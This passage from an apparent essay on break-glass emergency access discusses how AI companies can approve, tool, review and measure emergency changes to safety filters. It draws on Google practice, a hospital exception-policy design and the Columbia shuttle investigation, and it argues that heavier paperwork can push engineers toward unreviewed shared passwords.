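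Barrett and colleagues suggest using multi-party authorization during an incident, so that engineers can bypass slow code review and version control but still need another person's approval. This would keep the most important protection against an insider but give up some of the checks for mistakes.

The main objection to quick approval is that it may become careless. Google has some experience of this with Upvote, a system for employees who want to run software that is not on the company's approved list. Upvote approves some programs automatically and lets a set number of colleagues approve others. Adkins and colleagues report that it has been very effective at keeping out malware, although employees sometimes approve video games. An AI company could accept that leniency for a feature flag that changes a menu, but not for an exemption from a weapons filter.

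Fast approval also costs money, because someone has to be available at night. A small company could pay for fast approval of loosening changes first, since it least wants anyone to make those alone.

### A safe tool for every repeated emergency

Barrett and colleagues take repeated use of break-glass access for the same task as a sign that engineers need a safer way to do it. If on-call engineers open a broad session every week to lower one classifier's threshold, the company could give them a tool that changes only that threshold, within a tested range.

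Beekley and Bird rank automation first among their methods for changing production, followed by a tool that guides a person through the change, a single command that a colleague approves, and finally break-glass access. Engineers file a feature request when a manual change has no automation, and a bug report when automation should have handled the change but failed. For planned work, they should build the tool before making the change.

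Some tools, however, would take more time to build than they would ever save. Beekley and Bird's team still changes one unusual set of credentials by hand, with a colleague approving the commands, because automating the task would save only a couple of hours a year. If the tool took 40 hours to build, it would need 20 years to save that much time. But safeguards also prevent mistakes, and a tool that stopped one accidental loosening of a weapons filter could justify the 40 hours even if engineers used it only twice a year.

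A new tool can also make it easier to do the wrong thing. A button that turns off a crashing classifier would save time in every outage, but engineers would probably press it more often than they used to open a break-glass session to do the same thing. Such a tool should still require a second person's approval. It must also be reliable, because engineers may go back to break-glass access when it is down.

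### Turning recurring exceptions into planned ones

Some repeated emergencies need a new rule more than a new tool. In a design for hospitals, Ardagna, De Capitani di Vimercati and colleagues, in *Regulating Exceptions in Healthcare using Policy Spaces*, divide requests for patient records into four groups, which the system checks in this order:

1. Normal permissions cover everyday work, and the system grants these requests.
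2. Firm denials cover access that nobody should have, and breaking the glass does not override them.
3. Planned exceptions cover unusual but foreseeable needs, each with its own conditions.
4. Unplanned exceptions are everything else. The system grants the request and logs it for a supervisor.

The supervisor then uses the log to move recurring cases into one of the first three groups. In the worked example, a doctor suspects that someone has abused a four-year-old patient. A planned exception already lets the investigating police officer read the child's record, but no rule covers the social worker, so she has to break the glass. The supervisor reviews her access, sees that such requests are common in abuse cases, and may add a planned exception for them.

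Planned exceptions contain two kinds of rule, authorizations and restrictions. A request needs to satisfy only one authorization, but it must satisfy every restriction that applies to it. Authorizations alone therefore cannot guarantee a limit. If one authorization lets medical staff read records in an emergency, another might still let in someone else, but a restriction to medical staff would keep everyone else out. At an AI company, an authorization could let the on-call engineer lower a threshold during an open incident. A restriction could require every solo change to stay within the tested range, whichever authorization permitted it.

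Suppose a company sorts the 12 emergency changes from one month, out of 400 changes in all:

| What the engineers did alone | Uses | New rule |
|---|---|---|
| Lowered a threshold within the tested range during an incident | 7 | Planned exception |
| Changed a flag on a test service with no customers | 3 | Normal permission |
| Switched off a weapons filter during an outage | 1 | Firm denial without a second person |
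| Repaired a fault nobody had seen before | 1 | Remains unplanned |

If the same month happened again, the company would record one unplanned use, and its emergency share would fall from 3% to 0.25%. But engineers would still make 11 of the 12 changes alone, so the company should report planned exceptions alongside the emergency share.

This sorting can resemble normalization, since the company reclassifies something it used to treat as exceptional. NASA used a reassuring label, "in-family", for problems within its engineers' experience, and problems with that label got less attention. The hospital design is safer in one respect, because the supervisor can review the whole pattern and set conditions before the next request. An AI company could make each planned exception expire after six months unless someone justifies it again.

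Ardagna and colleagues expect their design to reduce break-glass use considerably, but they do not test it on a hospital's logs. Their rule of always granting an unplanned request suits hospitals better than AI companies, where an unforeseen request to loosen a filter can often wait for a phone call. A firm denial, however, can be too strict, because whoever wrote it may not have foreseen an emergency in which it does harm. Letting two people jointly override the denial reduces that danger.

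### Weekly review and a limit on emergency use

A weekly review by an engineer's own team will encourage people to use the normal route only if the team thinks they should. If everyone used the emergency route that week, the review may confirm the habit. Someone from outside the team can ask questions that the team has stopped asking. Beekley and Bird say that whenever someone on their team at Google uses break-glass access, a member of a central team comes to ask for a good reason. The outside reviewer needs to be independent of the team. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that NASA's safety engineers depended on the programme they were supposed to supervise.

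A company could also limit emergency changes and require a redesign when people exceed the limit. Google's reliability teams use error budgets, which allow a certain amount of failure and require teams to work together to reduce risk once they reach the limit. Under a similar emergency budget, if more than 3% of the changes people make in a quarter went through the emergency route, the team would have to pause some of its other work and fix whatever keeps sending people there.

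People can meet such a limit without changing much. They might make four changes in one emergency session and count them as one, or ask for standing access. The limit might also make an engineer hesitate during a real attack because the team has almost reached it. And if managers raise it to 5% after the first breach and to 8% after the second, it no longer restrains emergency use.

A limit that counts only emergency uses with no linked incident would not penalize a team for a month of real attacks. Exceeding the limit should lead to engineering work on the normal route, not a mark against the people who used the emergency one. Someone outside the team should have to approve any increase in the limit.

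### Why heavier paperwork can backfire

The cheapest response to overuse is a longer form. In the model, this raises *R*, and it works as long as engineers have only two routes. Many also have a hidden one, such as a shared administrator password. Suppose that using the password takes 8 minutes and leads to no review, but that engineers dislike breaking the rules and fear getting caught, which together cost them 40. The total cost to an engineer is then:

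| Route | Routine change (*c* = 1) | Urgent change (*c* = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, 45 minutes | 45 | 135 |
| Emergency, with a review burden of 30 | 35 | 45 |
| Emergency, with a review burden of 50 | 55 | 65 |
| Shared password | 48 | 64 |

With the lighter burden, engineers use the emergency route for both kinds of change. With the longer form, they return to the normal route for routine changes, as the company wanted, but use the shared password for urgent ones, which nobody will then review. If the company had kept the lighter burden and cut the normal route to 20 minutes, that route would count as 20 for a routine change and 60 for an urgent one. Engineers would then use the normal route for routine changes and the emergency route for urgent ones.

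The numbers are invented, but people do go around controls that get in their way. Barrett and colleagues warn that engineers without an adequate place to test their work will test it on the live system. Nurses also found a hidden way around a control when they took drugs from the cabinet while a colleague was logged in.

Paperwork can also stop people from acting at all. After foam hit the space shuttle Columbia, engineers asked for images to look for damage. Managers cancelled the first request and apologized to the Defense Department because the engineers had not used the proper channels. They then asked the engineers to show a "mandatory need" for the images but did not tell them how. The engineers could not prove that the damage was dangerous without the images. An engineer who has to prove that an attack is serious before tightening a filter could face the same problem.

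Some paperwork is worth keeping because a reviewer needs an incident number and a sentence about what the engineer saw. The engineer can supply most other details the next day. Adkins and colleagues suggest introducing strict requirements gradually. A company could make the incident number optional at first, show a helpful error message when someone enters an invalid one, and require it only after most people enter it correctly.

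### Telling a healthy route from a habitual one

The emergency share alone cannot show whether a route has become habitual. Here are two invented teams with the same share over one month:

| Measurement | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency share | 3% (12 of 400) | 3% (12 of 400) |
| Uses giving the most common reason | 3 | 9 |
| Uses with no linked incident | 1 | 8 |
| Median time to review | 40 minutes | 6 days |
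| Settings neither restored nor approved afterwards | 0 | 5 |

Team A probably had a difficult month. Team B seems to be using the emergency route for ordinary work, and the problem behind all nine uses is the first one to fix. If the team used the route each time to stop a classifier from blocking harmless coding questions, it needs a better classifier or a narrow tool for making that change. A reviewer should also check the dates, because nine uses on a single night might only mean that one attacker kept coming back.

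Eight uses of the emergency route with no linked incident are a stronger warning, but a team can lower that count by opening an incident a minute before every change. A reviewer can check for this by looking for incidents that contain nothing but the change.

The average time to review can be misleading if it counts only finished reviews. A team that reviewed two uses within an hour and ignored the other ten would appear prompt. Reporting the age of the oldest unreviewed use solves this. Adkins, Beyer and colleagues (2021), in *Google系统架构解密*, the Chinese edition of Google's book on secure systems, want emergency deployments kept few so that auditors can tell malicious use from legitimate use.

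Settings that nobody restores are perhaps the clearest sign that emergency access has become routine, because an emergency should end. If five thresholds are still at their emergency values a month later and no second person has approved them, the emergency route has become a way to make permanent changes alone. The count of unrestored settings should also include exemptions and feature flags, which people forget just as easily.

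arc42's *Least privilege*, a guide to software quality, gives some sample targets for emergency access. Every use should have an approved ticket, expire automatically within about 4 hours, and receive a review within about 2 business days. These are illustrations, with no evidence behind the particular numbers, and two days would be far too long for a disabled weapons filter. But targets like these give a team something definite to miss, which makes a gradual slide easier to notice.

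### Why zero use is not proof of health

If a team never uses its emergency route, the log doesn't show why. The team may have had no emergencies, or its engineers may have forgotten how the route works, been put off by the form, or found a shared password.

A short gap in emergency uses can be due to chance. If a team averages two uses a month and they occur independently, about 14% of months will have none. Only about 1 in 400 quarters will have none, so after a quarter without any, something has probably changed. The normal route may have become faster, or people may be using a hidden route.

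Incident records can help show whether engineers delayed an urgent change or made it without using either the approval or emergency route. Suppose engineers knew at 2:10 a.m. which threshold to change, but the new value didn't reach the servers until 2:55. Someone should ask why they waited. If the value instead changed at 2:12 with neither an approval nor an emergency entry, someone should ask how the change was made.

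Practice also keeps the count from being zero for the wrong reason. Beekley and Bird's team uses its break-glass process regularly even when nothing is wrong. A company that does this should label the drills in the log and count them separately. Otherwise they would look like emergency uses without an incident, and a team that practised every month would seem to be overusing emergency access.
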